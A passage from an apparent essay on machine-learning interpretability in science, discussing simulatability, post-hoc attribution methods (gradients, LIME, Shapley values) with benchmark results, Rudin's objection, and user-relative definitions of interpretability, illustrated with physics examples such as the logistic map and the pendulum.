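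Virgolin and colleagues' interpretability score for Newton's law drops by eight points when $r\cdot r$ is rewritten as $r^2$, which no physicist would call a loss of interpretability. The score is also imprecise. They fitted it to 73 data points, it accounts for about half of the variation, and its average error is 26%, so only large differences between scores mean much.

A more serious problem is that the variables in the survey had no meaning. It is useful to know that a function is bounded between −1 and 1, but Lipton's decomposability requires the parts of a model to have meanings, and nobody could find any in a formula written only in terms of $x_1$ and $x_2$. The survey therefore probably measured skill at algebra.

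Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues followed up with *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)* (2021), in which 61 engineering students repeatedly picked the more interpretable of two formulas while an algorithm learned their preferences. The students' rankings resembled one another more than the 2020 score or a ranking by size, although some pairs of students disagreed strongly. The students moderately preferred the formulas the algorithm found with their help, mainly when the formulas were complicated. Nadizar, Rovito and colleagues later found, in *An Analysis of the Ingredients for Learning Interpretable Symbolic Regression Models*, that people who gave only a little feedback tended to prefer predefined formulas to the tailored ones.

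### A short law with long consequences

All these experiments used models that give their answer in one go. A physical law usually describes a small step, and scientists get a prediction by applying it over and over. The following rule, known as the logistic map, turns a number between 0 and 1 into another such number:

$$x_{n+1} = 4x_n(1-x_n).$$

It scores 76.2 by the survey's formula, slightly above Newton's law. Anyone can work out that 0.3 is followed by 0.84, then 0.5376, then about 0.994. If the starting value is 0.300001 instead, the two sequences still nearly agree after ten steps, at 0.0434 and 0.0430, but after twenty steps one is at 0.942 and the other at 0.033.

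A change of variable shows why. Write $x_n = \sin^2\theta_n$. Then $1-x_n = \cos^2\theta_n$, and the rule becomes

$$x_{n+1} = 4\sin^2\theta_n\cos^2\theta_n = \sin^2(2\theta_n).$$

Each step doubles the angle, so it also doubles any error in it. After twenty steps, the error is $2^{20}$ times larger, or about a million times, so an initial error of one millionth grows to about one.

Twenty steps take only 60 operations, well under the hundred or so at which Slack and colleagues' participants gave up. The map therefore seems to be simulatable by both size and length of calculation. But a person who rounds to six decimal places will get the twentieth value wrong even if they follow the method correctly. Rounding is hard to avoid because the number of decimals doubles at every step, and the exact twentieth value has more than a million. Measurement error in the starting value has the same effect,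 however carefully the person calculates.

Much accepted physics is like this. Newton's law gives two orbiting bodies paths that a student can draw, such as ellipses. With three bodies there is no general formula of any practical use, so astronomers compute the orbits in small steps, and many arrangements magnify errors much as the map does. The flow of water or air at ordinary speeds obeys the Navier–Stokes equations:

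$$\rho\left(\frac{\partial \mathbf{u}}{\partial t} + \mathbf{u}\cdot\nabla\mathbf{u}\right) = -\nabla p + \mu\nabla^2\mathbf{u}, \qquad \nabla\cdot\mathbf{u} = 0.$$

The left side of the main equation is the density $\rho$ times the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid with velocity $\mathbf{u}$. The right side adds the force from the pressure $p$ and the friction between neighbouring layers, which depends on the viscosity $\mu$. The short equation means that the fluid keeps its volume. When the flow is turbulent, simulating every eddy takes a number of grid points that grows, by a standard estimate, as the 9/4 power of the Reynolds number, which compares the fluid's inertia with its friction. At a Reynolds number of one million, the computer has to update about 30 trillion points at every time step.

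To apply simulatability to physics, then, one has to say what counts as the model. If it is the law, the logistic map passes easily, but that says little about whether anyone can foresee what the system will do. If it is the whole calculation from the starting state to the forecast, turbulence and the three-body problem fail, and so does a good part of established physics. A twenty-question decision tree trained on flow simulations would be easier to follow than the Navier–Stokes equations, and I doubt—

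as most physicists probably would—that it explains anything about turbulence. The formula for the patch of dye shows the reverse. It has the lowest score in the table, yet it gives the concentration at any later time in a single calculation.

### What each notion gives a scientist

Simulatability mainly helps people check a model. A person who can work through one step of the logistic map, or one update of a fluid simulation, can test whether a program does that step correctly before letting it repeat the step a billion times. A scientist can also test a short formula on cases where the answer is obvious. For example, a formula for how dye spreads in a current should show it spreading equally in both directions when the current stops.

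Small size also makes a model easier to reuse. *Interpretable Symbolic Regression for Data Science* (2023) lists inspection, debugging and adaptation by hand as the main advantages of a formula. An engineer can take the diffusion term from the equation for the channel and put it into the equation for a lake, but could not reuse one branch of a million-question tree this way. A formula can be checked and reused even if it is false. For example, the quadratic fit to the bending beam is very easy to simulate, but it wrongly predicts that the beam moves back as the force grows.

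Decomposability comes closest to what physicists want from parameters. It can apply even to turbulence, because every term in the Navier–Stokes equations has a meaning even when nobody can follow the flow. But Lipton asks only for an intuitive explanation, and describing a weight as a "strength of association" is enough. A physicist also expects a coefficient to hold across settings, so the viscosity of water at a given temperature should be the same in a pipe, a river and a laboratory instrument that measures it. The 500 weights of the linear sensor model have a meaning in Lipton's sense, but they may all change when someone moves one sensor.

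The benefit of algorithmic transparency is that two laboratories with the same data and settings get the same model, though it may be the same wrong model if the right term was missing from the list of candidates. It doesn't give the model physical meaning or make its predictions easier to check. Symbolic regression usually doesn't guarantee the same result each time because its search is random, which is partly why Virgolin and colleagues ran theirs 50 times on each dataset. Physicists can accept this because they can test a formula on new data however it was found.

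## Explanations produced after training

A post-hoc explanation is information about a trained model, such as a neural network, that comes from a separate analysis and doesn't require people to follow the model's calculations. Lipton notes that such explanations often leave it unclear how the model works, but they let people keep an accurate, opaque model and examine it afterwards. He thinks humans are interpretable only in this sense, since people may well make decisions by one process and explain them by another.

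He lists four forms. An explanation can be text, usually from a second model. In one project, a program learned to act in a game while another learned to imitate human players' explanations, and nothing guaranteed that its sentences described what the first program was doing. An explanation can also be a visualization. When researchers altered pictures to excite certain units of an image classifier, dog faces appeared all over the pictures, probably because the training images included so many animals. An explanation by example shows which past cases the model treats as most similar to the new one. A local explanation describes what one particular prediction depends on.

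Lipton warns that people who tune explanations to satisfy an audience may end up with plausible but misleading ones. He compares this to college admissions, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised discrimination.

### Gradients, local fits and Shapley values

Suppose a network has learned exactly how far a patch of dye drifts, $d = vt$. For a current of 2 metres per minute and a time of 3 minutes, it predicts 6 metres.

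Gradient saliency takes the derivative of the output $f$ with respect to each input, at the case in question:

$$R_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

Here the derivative is 3 for speed and 2 for time. For an image, there is one derivative per pixel, and together they make a saliency map. The map applies only to that image, and Lipton points out that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.

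A derivative measures sensitivity, which can differ a lot from contribution. For example, with round numbers, the quadratic fit to the bending beam is $u = 4F - F^2$. Its derivative is zero at $F = 2$, although the beam would not have moved at all without the force.

A local linear approximation replaces the model, near one case, with a simpler one. The best-known version is called LIME. It generates points $z_k$ around the case, runs the model on them, and fits a weighted sum of the inputs to the results:

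$$\min_{w_0,\,w}\ \sum_k \pi(z_k)\,\big(f(z_k) - w_0 - w\cdot z_k\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|.$$

The factor $\pi(z_k)$ is larger for points closer to the case, and the penalty $\lambda$ keeps the number of nonzero weights small. The weights $w_i$ are the explanation. With no penalty and a tiny neighbourhood, they equal the derivatives. A wider neighbourhood can give different weights. If a river moves no sand until the water reaches a certain speed, the derivative just below that speed is zero, but a fit that includes points above it has a positive slope. The explanation therefore depends partly on the width the user chooses.

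Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Let $v(S)$ be the prediction for someone who knows only the inputs in the set $S$. With $n$ inputs, the value for input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \not\ni i} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big).$$

An input's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when that input is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the inputs one at a time. The values add up to the difference between the full prediction and the prediction with no inputs revealed.

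The formula does not specify what value to use for an unknown input. One option is a baseline value. With a baseline of zero for both inputs, speed and time are each credited with 3 metres, because neither moves the dye without the other. With a baseline of 1 for both, only 5 metres are divided, 2 to speed and 3 to time. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) recommends a baseline with a physical meaning and warns that some methods set one implicitly, which users can easily overlook. Exact calculation is also infeasible for models with many inputs, since 458 inputs have about $10^{138}$ subsets.

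All three methods treat the model as a function from inputs to outputs. Wetzel and colleagues call this functional interpretation, as opposed to a mechanistic interpretation of the operations inside.

### Two gauges on a sealed vessel

A chemist records the temperature $T$ and pressure $P$ of a gas in a sealed, rigid vessel, along with the rate of a reaction in it. Pressure is proportional to temperature as long as the amount of gas stays the same. Suppose the rate also rises in a straight line over the narrow range of the records. If the chemist measures all three quantities from their averages and rescales them, they are the same number in every record. The models $T$, $P$ and $(T+P)/2$ then predict the rate equally well, but the explanations differ:

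| Model | Derivatives for $(T, P)$ | Shapley shares, unknown reading set to average | Shapley shares, unknown reading inferred from the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T$ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| $P$ | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| $(T+P)/2$ | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |

The derivatives are faithful to each model, since the first model does ignore pressure. But nobody can tell from the records which explanation is right about the vessel, and more records of the same kind would not help. Even $3T - 2P$ fits perfectly, with credits of 3 and −2. If the chemist trains a linear model by gradient descent from zero weights, the result is the even split, because the two inputs are always equal and so their weights change by the same amount. The even split is therefore a result of the training algorithm and is not evidence about the chemistry.

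In the last column, pressure gets half the credit even from a model that does not contain it. Each reading can be worked out from the other, so either alone gives the full prediction $t$. Whichever comes first gets all the credit and the second gets none, which averages to $t/2$ each. This is misleading as a description of the model but correct about the records, where either gauge is enough to predict the rate.

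Inputs in real data are rarely identical but often correlated, and *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* puts correlated inputs first among the recurring limitations it discusses. Scientists sometimes use attributions to decide which inputs to keep. A model that uses only those inputs may predict as well as the original without reflecting the right mechanisms, especially when the discarded inputs correlate with the remaining ones.

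### Tests against a known answer

With real data, scientists usually judge an explanation by whether it looks physically reasonable. A network may be using something else entirely, so this is weak evidence. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, built a problem where they knew the right answer. They generated a million artificial maps of sea-surface temperature with 458 grid points each, and gave the points the same correlations as in real observations. The quantity to predict was a sum of separate effects:

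$$y = C_1(x_1) + C_2(x_2) + \dots + C_{458}(x_{458}).$$

Here $x_i$ is the temperature at point $i$, relative to normal. Each $C_i$ is made of straight line segments and is zero when $x_i$ is zero. The true contribution of point $i$ is then $C_i(x_i)$. A trained network with six hidden layers accounted for over 99% of the variation in $y$ on new maps. The team compared the explanations with the true contributions on 100,000 of these maps.

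A follow-up, *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022), used artificial images of 65 by 65 pixels that contained circular and square frames. A convolutional network, a type suited to images, classified each image by whether circles or squares covered more area, with more than 99% accuracy. Relative to a blank image, every pixel of a circle should count towards the answer "circles" and every pixel of a square should count against it.

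Both studies also included several other methods. Input × gradient multiplies each derivative by the input's value. Integrated gradients averages the derivative along a straight path from a baseline to the input and multiplies that average by the difference between the two. For the beam at $F = 3$, the derivative is −2 and input × gradient gives −6, whereas integrated gradients gives 3, which is the actual displacement. Occlusion sets one input to zero and records the change in the output. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output back through the network and divides it at each layer in proportion to what each connection contributed. Deep SHAP approximates Shapley values.

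| Method | Correlation with truth, temperature maps | Correlation with truth, example images of frames |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | about 0 | measures something else |
| Input × gradient | about 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Integrated gradients | about 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Occlusion | about 0.8 | not tested |
| Deep SHAP | not tested | 0.5–0.6 |
| Relevance propagation, basic rule | about 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Relevance propagation, positive contributions only | loses the sign | 0.1–0.2 |
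| Relevance propagation, both rules combined | not tested | 0.8–0.9 |

The gradient's zero means that a scientist who reads a saliency map as a map of contributions may be looking at something unrelated to them. It is not evidence that the gradient measures sensitivity poorly, because the benchmark measures contribution.

The team also applied input × gradient to a linear regression on the temperature maps, and the resulting attributions had an average correlation of only about 0.55 with the true ones. For a linear model with a baseline of zero, input × gradient gives exactly what each input contributes to the output. The whole shortfall therefore came from the model, which accounted for just 65% of the variation. The network's correlation of 0.8 may fall short of 1 partly for a similar reason. Neighbouring patches of ocean warm and cool together, so the network could have assigned some of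 one patch's effect to another with little change in its predictions, much as in the vessel.

In another experiment, Mamalakis and colleagues subtracted 1 from every pixel of the frame images and changed the offsets in the network's first layer to compensate. For a single weight $w$ and offset $b$, the calculation is

$$w(x-1) + (b+w) = wx + b,$$

so every prediction stayed the same. The pixels of the frames, which had been 1, were now 0. Input × gradient and most forms of relevance propagation always assign zero credit to a zero input, and they now ignored the bodies of the frames. So did integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. Deep SHAP gave much the same result as before. Climate scientists make this kind of change whenever they convert kelvins to degrees Celsius, and a sea at exactly 0 °C should not lose its influence as a result.

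Mamalakis and colleagues then tested a more realistic problem, counting atmospheric rivers (long, narrow bands of water vapour) in simulated weather. The explanations disagreed widely, and several were mostly noise. The correct explanation is unknown for this problem, and the network was correct only 62% of the time. The artificial benchmarks have limits too, since the temperature problem has no interactions between places and, as Mamalakis and colleagues acknowledge, may not represent more complex physics. Computing exact Shapley values for comparison requires the full distribution of the data, which is why *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) supplies artificial datasets with known distributions.

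Other tests concern suppressor variables, which help a model but have no relation to the target. Suppose the dye sensor shines a flickering lamp through the water and reads $x_1 = c + h$, where $c$ is the concentration and $h$ is the flicker. A second sensor measures only the lamp and reads $x_2 = h$. The perfect model is $x_1 - x_2$, so the derivatives are 1 and −1, and the lamp seems as important as the dye. If $c$ and $h$ are independent and normally distributed around zero with equal variance, the first sensor alone accounts for half the variation in the concentration, the second alone for none, and the two together for all of it. The lamp still gets credit when unknown readings are inferred from known ones, as in the last column for the vessel. For readings of $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, its Shapley value is 0.25 out of a total of 2.

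*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analyses a similar two-input problem. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) tested popular methods on artificial linear data, and many performed poorly. Its standard was that an input can be important only if it is statistically associated with the target. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), methods that fail this standard cannot answer causal questions. They may also suggest useless interventions, since altering a suppressor changes the model's output but not the target.

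That standard is debatable. The credit given to the second sensor describes the sensor model correctly, and an engineer who removed that sensor as unimportant would ruin the instrument. The mistake is to conclude that the lamp has something to do with the dye.

### Rudin's objection

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. An explanation that agreed with the black box everywhere would be an equivalent model, so nobody would need the original. Any other explanation is wrong in some cases, and users may not know which. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, she also held that people give up little by avoiding black boxes, because an interpretable model with similar accuracy exists whenever a black box predicts well. Her examples include loans, reoffending, patterns in brain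 recordings and even image classification.

The first part of this argument holds only if an explanation must represent the whole model. A scientist may want to know only some of the model's properties, such as how the expected reaction rate changes with temperature. A curve of that relationship can be correct even though it leaves out most of what the model does.

Freiesleben and colleagues agree that scientists should prefer an interpretable model when it predicts well. But such models can be hard to find for complicated phenomena, and narrowing the search takes knowledge that scientists often lack. Freiesleben and colleagues also warn that conclusions from a simple model that fits poorly are unreliable, as the linear regression on the temperature maps illustrates. As a compromise, they mention partly interpretable models, such as a differential equation that contains an unrestricted function.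 The examples in their summary of Rudin do not include a physical field such as a turbulent flow, so it is unclear how far her claim about accuracy extends to physics.

### From the model to the phenomenon

Freiesleben and colleagues have worked out when analyzing a model supports scientific inference rather than just an audit of the model. They doubt that a network's individual weights or units will ever correspond to anything in the phenomenon being studied, so they treat only the whole network as a representation of it.

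What the whole represents depends on how people trained it. Suppose a model must give one number $a$ for every case with inputs $x$, and the penalty is the squared error. The expected penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-a)^2 \mid X=x\big] = \operatorname{Var}(Y\mid X=x) + \big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=x]-a\big)^2,$$

where $Y$ is the target. The best possible answer is therefore the average of $Y$ among cases with those inputs. With absolute error it is the median, and for a classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy penalty it is the probability of each class. These are facts about the phenomenon, even if none of the network's weights means anything. A well-trained network approximates them.

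The published version of the paper turns this into four steps, with an example from Portuguese schools, where grades run from 0 to 20. A researcher wants to know how students' mathematics grades relate to their Portuguese grades. A linear model that predicts the mathematics grade from the Portuguese grade alone has a slope of 0.77 and a mean squared error of 16.0 on new students. A network that also uses the other information about the students, such as their age and parents' education, reduces the error to 8.9.

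The researcher first writes the question as a statistical quantity, here $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_p]$, the average mathematics grade $Y$ among students with Portuguese grade $X_p$.

The second step is to check whether the best possible model, $m(X) = \mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]$, could answer the question. It uses all the inputs, so the researcher has to average over the others:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_p] = \mathbb{E}\big[m(X)\mid X_p\big].$$

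This works if the researcher also knows how the other characteristics vary among students with a given Portuguese grade. Freiesleben and colleagues use the term "property descriptor" for such a recipe for getting an answer from a model. The recipe has to be continuous, so that a nearly optimal model yields a nearly correct answer. If the question could not be answered even with the best possible model, there is no point in trying to answer it with a real one.

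Next, the researcher replaces the ideal model with the trained network, and the missing knowledge with data. For each Portuguese grade, the researcher averages the network's predictions over students with that grade. Few students have very high or very low grades, so Freiesleben and colleagues add copies of the data with the Portuguese grades shifted by up to three points. Their justification is that students' performance varies from day to day and teachers grade inconsistently.

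The last step is to estimate the uncertainty. One error arises because the trained network $\hat m$ is not the ideal model $m$, and another because the evaluation data are finite. If $g$ is the property descriptor and errors are squared, the expected model error is

$$\big(g(m) - \mathbb{E}[g(\hat m)]\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}\big[g(\hat m)\big],$$

where the average and the variance are over possible training sets. Retraining the network on resampled data gives an estimate of the variance, though it may be too low. It reveals nothing about the first term, the bias. The confidence intervals are therefore valid only if the bias is zero, and an earlier version of the paper by Freiesleben and colleagues calls the underlying assumption about the training algorithm strong and untestable. In the example, the relationship is clear for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 and very uncertain outside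 that range. Most of the uncertainty comes from the model.

The same approach shows which questions the chemist can answer from the records of the sealed vessel. The methods below are among those that Freiesleben and colleagues recommend for inference, and the answers are the same for all three models:

| Question | Method | Answer for the vessel |
|---|---|---|
| What is the best estimate of the rate from temperature alone? | Conditional partial dependence plot | A straight line |
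| How much worse is the prediction without temperature, if pressure is available? | Conditional feature importance | No worse |
| What is temperature's average share of the prediction? | Conditional Shapley value | Half |
| How does the estimate change with temperature at fixed pressure? | Individual conditional expectation curve | None, since this never occurs in the records |

Temperature has an importance of zero by one measure and one half by another, but the two measure different things. Freiesleben and colleagues think this explains meaningful disagreement between methods in general, because two valid methods for the same quantity must converge with enough data. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2025) explain which scientific inferences the various measures of feature importance support.

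The theory's assumptions are hard to meet in physics. It requires independent observations from a single distribution. Neighbouring pixels in a film of dye are far from independent, and a forecast for a warmer climate concerns a different distribution. The evaluation data must also be realistic, but much of the available software varies each input separately, which for the vessel would produce readings that the gas cannot. With images, questions about objects are hard even to state in terms of pixels. Researchers could also estimate many of these quantities directly from the data without a network, and Freiesleben and colleagues cite early evidence that specialized statistical methods may do so better for standard tasks. They see more use for their approach when someone has already built a good predictive model and wants extra insight from it with little extra work.

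Most importantly, the results are associations. Interpreting them as causal requires further assumptions, such as that the inputs do not influence one another and that they cause the target. The first assumption fails in the vessel, because temperature determines pressure.

Some scientists would settle for explanations that suggest hypotheses. Mengaldo (2025), in *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science*, imagines a network that predicts heatwaves in the Indochina Peninsula better than existing methods. Meteorologists would compare the data it relies on with the precursors they already know, and investigate any differences. He requires the explanation to be accurate, reproducible and understandable, and he assumes that the model is causal. The three requirements are not enough without that assumption, because a model of the vessel that used only pressure could have an explanation that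 met all three but was wrong about what drives the reaction.

The chemist can find out by pumping in argon while holding the temperature constant. The pressure rises, but the concentrations of the reacting gases stay the same, and in the simplest case the rate does too. $T$ is the only one of the three models that predicts this constant rate.

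## Definitions that depend on the user

The chemist needed some knowledge of gases to think of pumping in argon. Someone without that knowledge could look at the same three models of the vessel and find nothing to test. Many researchers therefore define interpretability as a relation between a model and a person, so the same model can be interpretable to a chemist but not to a first-year student.

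### Understandable to whom?

Doshi-Velez and Kim call a machine-learning system interpretable to the extent that someone can explain or present it to a person "in understandable terms". They adapted the wording from a dictionary and admit that a formal definition of explanation remains elusive. Their definition leaves open what counts as understandable, which they propose to determine by experiment at three levels.

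In an application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do the real task. If a learned model is supposed to help engineers find faults in pendulum clocks, the experimenters count the faults the engineers find with it. Doshi-Velez and Kim want a comparison with explanations written by people, since those might help just as much.

A human-grounded evaluation uses a simpler task, often with members of the public. Participants might pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input (forward simulation), or say what would need to change for the model to give a different output.

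A functionally grounded evaluation measures a proxy, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of terms in an equation, without involving people. Doshi-Velez and Kim think proxies are most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them. When researchers in equation discovery call a result interpretable because it has three terms, they are using a proxy, usually without such an experiment. The survey-based score for formulas was an attempt to derive a proxy from people's answers.

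Doshi-Velez and Kim also hypothesize that the right kind of explanation depends on the user's time and expertise. A doctor at a bedside has to understand an explanation quickly, whereas a scientist may have hours or days. Scientists may also care more about general patterns, such as which features govern the formation of galaxies, than about the reasons for a single output.

Some researchers define interpretability in terms of forward simulation. According to *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025), Been Kim, Rajiv Khanna and Oluwasanmi Koyejo suggested in 2016 that a method is interpretable if a user can predict its results correctly and efficiently. An advantage of this definition is that anyone can measure it, as researchers did in the experiments with decision trees and small networks. But it doesn't specify whether the user can study an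 explanation first, which matters a great deal if the user starts with a wrong belief.

### Constraints from the domain

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, call a model interpretable if it obeys constraints, specific to its domain, that make the model, its predictions or the data easier for people to understand. They write the typical training problem as

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(f,z_i) + C\,P(f) \quad\text{subject to } f \text{ obeying the hard constraints.}$$

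The sum is the average error on the data points $z_i$, and $\mathcal F$ is the set of models under consideration. $P(f)$ penalizes features that make the model harder to understand, and $C$ sets the weight of this penalty. Sparse equation discovery fits this template, with a penalty on the coefficients.

Rudin and colleagues expect no single best definition of interpretability, just as there is no single best measure of accuracy. Sparsity usually makes a model of tabular patient data more interpretable, but they doubt that anyone would find a photograph classifier interpretable because it used only a few pixels. Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) mentions a model of patients' recovery after prostate surgery. The model's curves, and the uncertainty around them, are constrained to be realistic.

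In physics the constraints can be laws. A pendulum of length $L$ at an angle $\theta$ from the vertical obeys

$$\theta'' = -\frac{g}{L}\sin\theta,$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and the two primes mean the second derivative in time. A physics-informed neural network takes a time $t$ and returns an angle $\hat\theta(t)$. Training makes the sum

$$\sum_j \Big(\hat\theta''(t_j) + \frac{g}{L}\sin\hat\theta(t_j)\Big)^2$$

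as small as possible at many chosen times $t_j$, and also fits the starting position and speed. It doesn't require any measurements of the motion. Rudin and colleagues call such models interpretable in the sense that they follow the laws someone gave them. They add that physicists might find a model uninterpretable if it learned from a known physical system but broke that system's laws.

This differs greatly from Lipton's transparency, because the network may have thousands of weights that mean nothing individually. The physicist understands only the equation, which they already understood before training. The constraint can also be wrong. For small angles $\sin\theta$ is close to $\theta$, and someone who supplied the simpler law $\theta'' = -(g/L)\,\theta$ would get a network that satisfies its constraint but fails on large swings. A network that had learned the true motion from data would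 violate the supplied law and count as uninterpretable.

Sometimes nobody knows which constraints to impose. Rudin and colleagues would like a network that separates the important patterns in metamaterials from one another. A metamaterial's repeating pattern of ingredients determines, for instance, whether it has a band gap (a range of frequencies that waves cannot pass through). But materials scientists often don't know the key patterns, so they can't tell the network's designers what to build in or check what the network finds. The definition gives the least guidance in this situation, which is where discovery often starts.

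### Extracting relevant knowledge

Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, define their subject as the use of models for the "extraction of relevant knowledge about domain relationships contained in data". Knowledge is relevant if it gives a particular audience insight into a problem they have chosen. Rowan and Doostan quote a different wording, in which the relationships can be contained in the data or learned by the model. This difference matters to scientists because a model can learn a relationship that doesn't exist outside the model.

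Murdoch and colleagues judge an interpretation by three criteria:

- Predictive accuracy is how well the model fits the relationships in the data. It includes whether errors are concentrated in certain cases and whether predictions survive small changes to the data.
- Descriptive accuracy is how objectively the interpretation captures what the model has learned, which is close to faithfulness.
- Relevancy is whether the interpretation gives its audience insight into their problem.

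The first two criteria distinguish errors that the other definitions can blur. With the linear regression on the temperature maps, the error lay in the model. With a saliency map of an excellent network, it may lie in the map. In their view, simple models tend to have high descriptive accuracy, sometimes at the expense of predictive accuracy, and post-hoc methods try to improve the description of a model whose predictions are already fixed. (Rudin and colleagues dispute that there is any general trade-off of this kind.)

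Several of Murdoch and colleagues' examples come from science. In one study, researchers trained networks to predict how cells in the visual system of macaques respond to images, then searched for the images that would excite each simulated cell most. Because such images can depend on the choice of model, the researchers fitted 18 models and looked for an image that was consistent across them. In another study, researchers looked for combinations of inputs that recurred along the branches of many decision trees, and identified interactions between genes in fruit-fly embryos with 80% accuracy. Murdoch and colleagues require this sort of stability, and say that nobody should interpret parts of a model that change when the data or the model changes slightly.

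The temperature and pressure models of the sealed vessel can both meet all three criteria even if they imply different causes of the reaction. Murdoch and colleagues allow for this, since they hold that interpretable machine learning generally describes non-causal relationships.

### Two routes to the same answer

Barbiero and colleagues complain that definitions like these don't tell anyone how to build an interpretable model or test for one. They propose a mathematical definition in which a function $h$ represents the user's own way of reaching an answer. A translation $\tau$ turns the model's inputs and outputs into the user's terms. A model $m$ is interpretable to the user through $\tau$ if, for every input $x$,

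$$\tau\big(m(x)\big) = h\big(\tau(x)\big).$$

Barbiero and colleagues use the term "inference equivariance" when two procedures give the same result. In one, the model computes its output and someone translates it. In the other, someone translates the input and the user works out the answer.

In their example, a model receives two numbers for each picture of a digit and returns 0 or 1. The translation turns the two numbers into answers to "is it a one?" and "is it red?", and the output into an answer to "is it even?". For a zero that isn't red, the model receives (0, 0) and returns 1, which translates as "even". A user who knows that all the digits are zeros or ones, and is told that the digit is neither a one nor red, also concludes that it is even. A translation that described every digit as a one would fail, because the user would have to give the same answer for every digit.

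Barbiero and colleagues conclude that any function is interpretable in principle, though perhaps not to a given person, because some $h$ and $\tau$ will always satisfy the equation. They also conclude that interpretability comes in degrees, since the equation may hold for only some inputs. When a simple model stands in for a complicated one as a surrogate explanation, they require checking both that the surrogate matches the original and that the user matches the surrogate.

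Checking takes a lot of computation, because $D$ yes-or-no inputs have $2^D$ possible combinations, and agreement on some of them doesn't guarantee agreement on the rest. An image of 10 by 10 black or white pixels has $2^{100}$ versions, or about $10^{30}$. That is far fewer than the number of atoms in the observable universe, usually estimated at around $10^{80}$, though Barbiero and colleagues say it is more. Even so, a computer that checked a billion images per second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all.

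Their remedy is to check a few concepts instead of the raw inputs. This works if the concepts contain all the information that matters for the output. For a film of a pendulum, the concepts could be its length and release angle. With 100 possible values for each, there are only 10,000 cases to check. But someone has to know, or find out, that the colour of the bob is irrelevant.

More than one set of labels can also pass the test. Barbiero and colleagues give an example in which the words for "one" and "zero" are swapped and every answer is still correct. Likewise, the vessel's rescaled temperature and pressure are equal in every record, so a user could swap their names without causing any disagreement.

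### A pendulum at 90 degrees

Under the approximation $\sin\theta\approx\theta$, a pendulum takes the same time for every full swing, however wide:

$$T_0 = 2\pi\sqrt{L/g}.$$

Many people learn this formula at school and never meet the exact one. If someone releases the pendulum from rest at an angle $\theta_0$, the exact period is

$$T = T_0\cdot\frac{2}{\pi}\int_0^{\pi/2}\frac{d\varphi}{\sqrt{1-\sin^2(\theta_0/2)\,\sin^2\varphi}}.$$

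At 90 degrees the integral is about 1.854, which makes the period 18% longer than $T_0$. Now suppose that a network has learned the exact periods from careful timings, and that a user knows only $T_0$. Both work in metres, degrees and seconds, so the translation changes nothing. These are the periods for a pendulum one metre long, with $g = 9.81$ metres per second squared (the last column adds a correction that the user might learn):

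| Release angle | User's formula $T_0$ | Accurate network | Difference | $T_0\,(1+\theta_0^2/16)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 2.006 s | 2.010 s | 0.2% | 2.010 s |
| 30° | 2.006 s | 2.041 s | 1.7% | 2.040 s |
| 60° | 2.006 s | 2.153 s | 7.3% | 2.144 s |
| 90° | 2.006 s | 2.368 s | 18.0% | 2.315 s |

Strictly speaking, the user disagrees with the network at every angle above zero. Barbiero and colleagues work with classification, where two answers either match or don't, so for a continuous quantity someone has to choose a tolerance. With a tolerance of 1%, the network is interpretable to this user up to about 23 degrees. A cruder model that always returns $T_0$ is interpretable to the same user at every angle. The more accurate network therefore counts as less interpretable to this user, but the ranking is reversed for a physicist who knows the exact formula.

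This result is reasonable if interpretability means being able to anticipate a machine. Someone who relies on the network and believes $T_0$ will be surprised by it, which could be dangerous in a control room. The same disagreement is useful to a scientist, because the 18% is the only thing in the table that the user didn't already know.

### Users as sets of possible beliefs

In the 2025 definition, the user has one fixed way of reaching an answer. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) replaces this with a class of "mental models" that the user can reason with. The equality holds if some member of the class gives the same answers as the model.

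They illustrate this with a model whose output depends on two yes-or-no inputs. Its score is high when exactly one input is "yes" and low otherwise. A student can reason only with weighted sums, $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$. For any such sum, the scores for (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to the same total as the scores for (1, 0) and (0, 1). The model's scores are low for the first pair and high for the second, so no choice of weights can match it. A researcher who can also handle a term that appears only when both inputs are "yes" can match it exactly, so the model is interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

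In this paper Barbiero and colleagues call the ability to predict outputs "essential (but not enough)", partly because users may predict a model correctly without understanding its internal behaviour. They add three more requirements and call all four symmetries, meaning properties that stay the same under a transformation:

- The model can compress its input without losing information that matters for the output, as when length and release angle replace a film.
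- Its concepts apply to the same objects as the user's concepts. If the model has a variable called "length", it must be what the user calls length.
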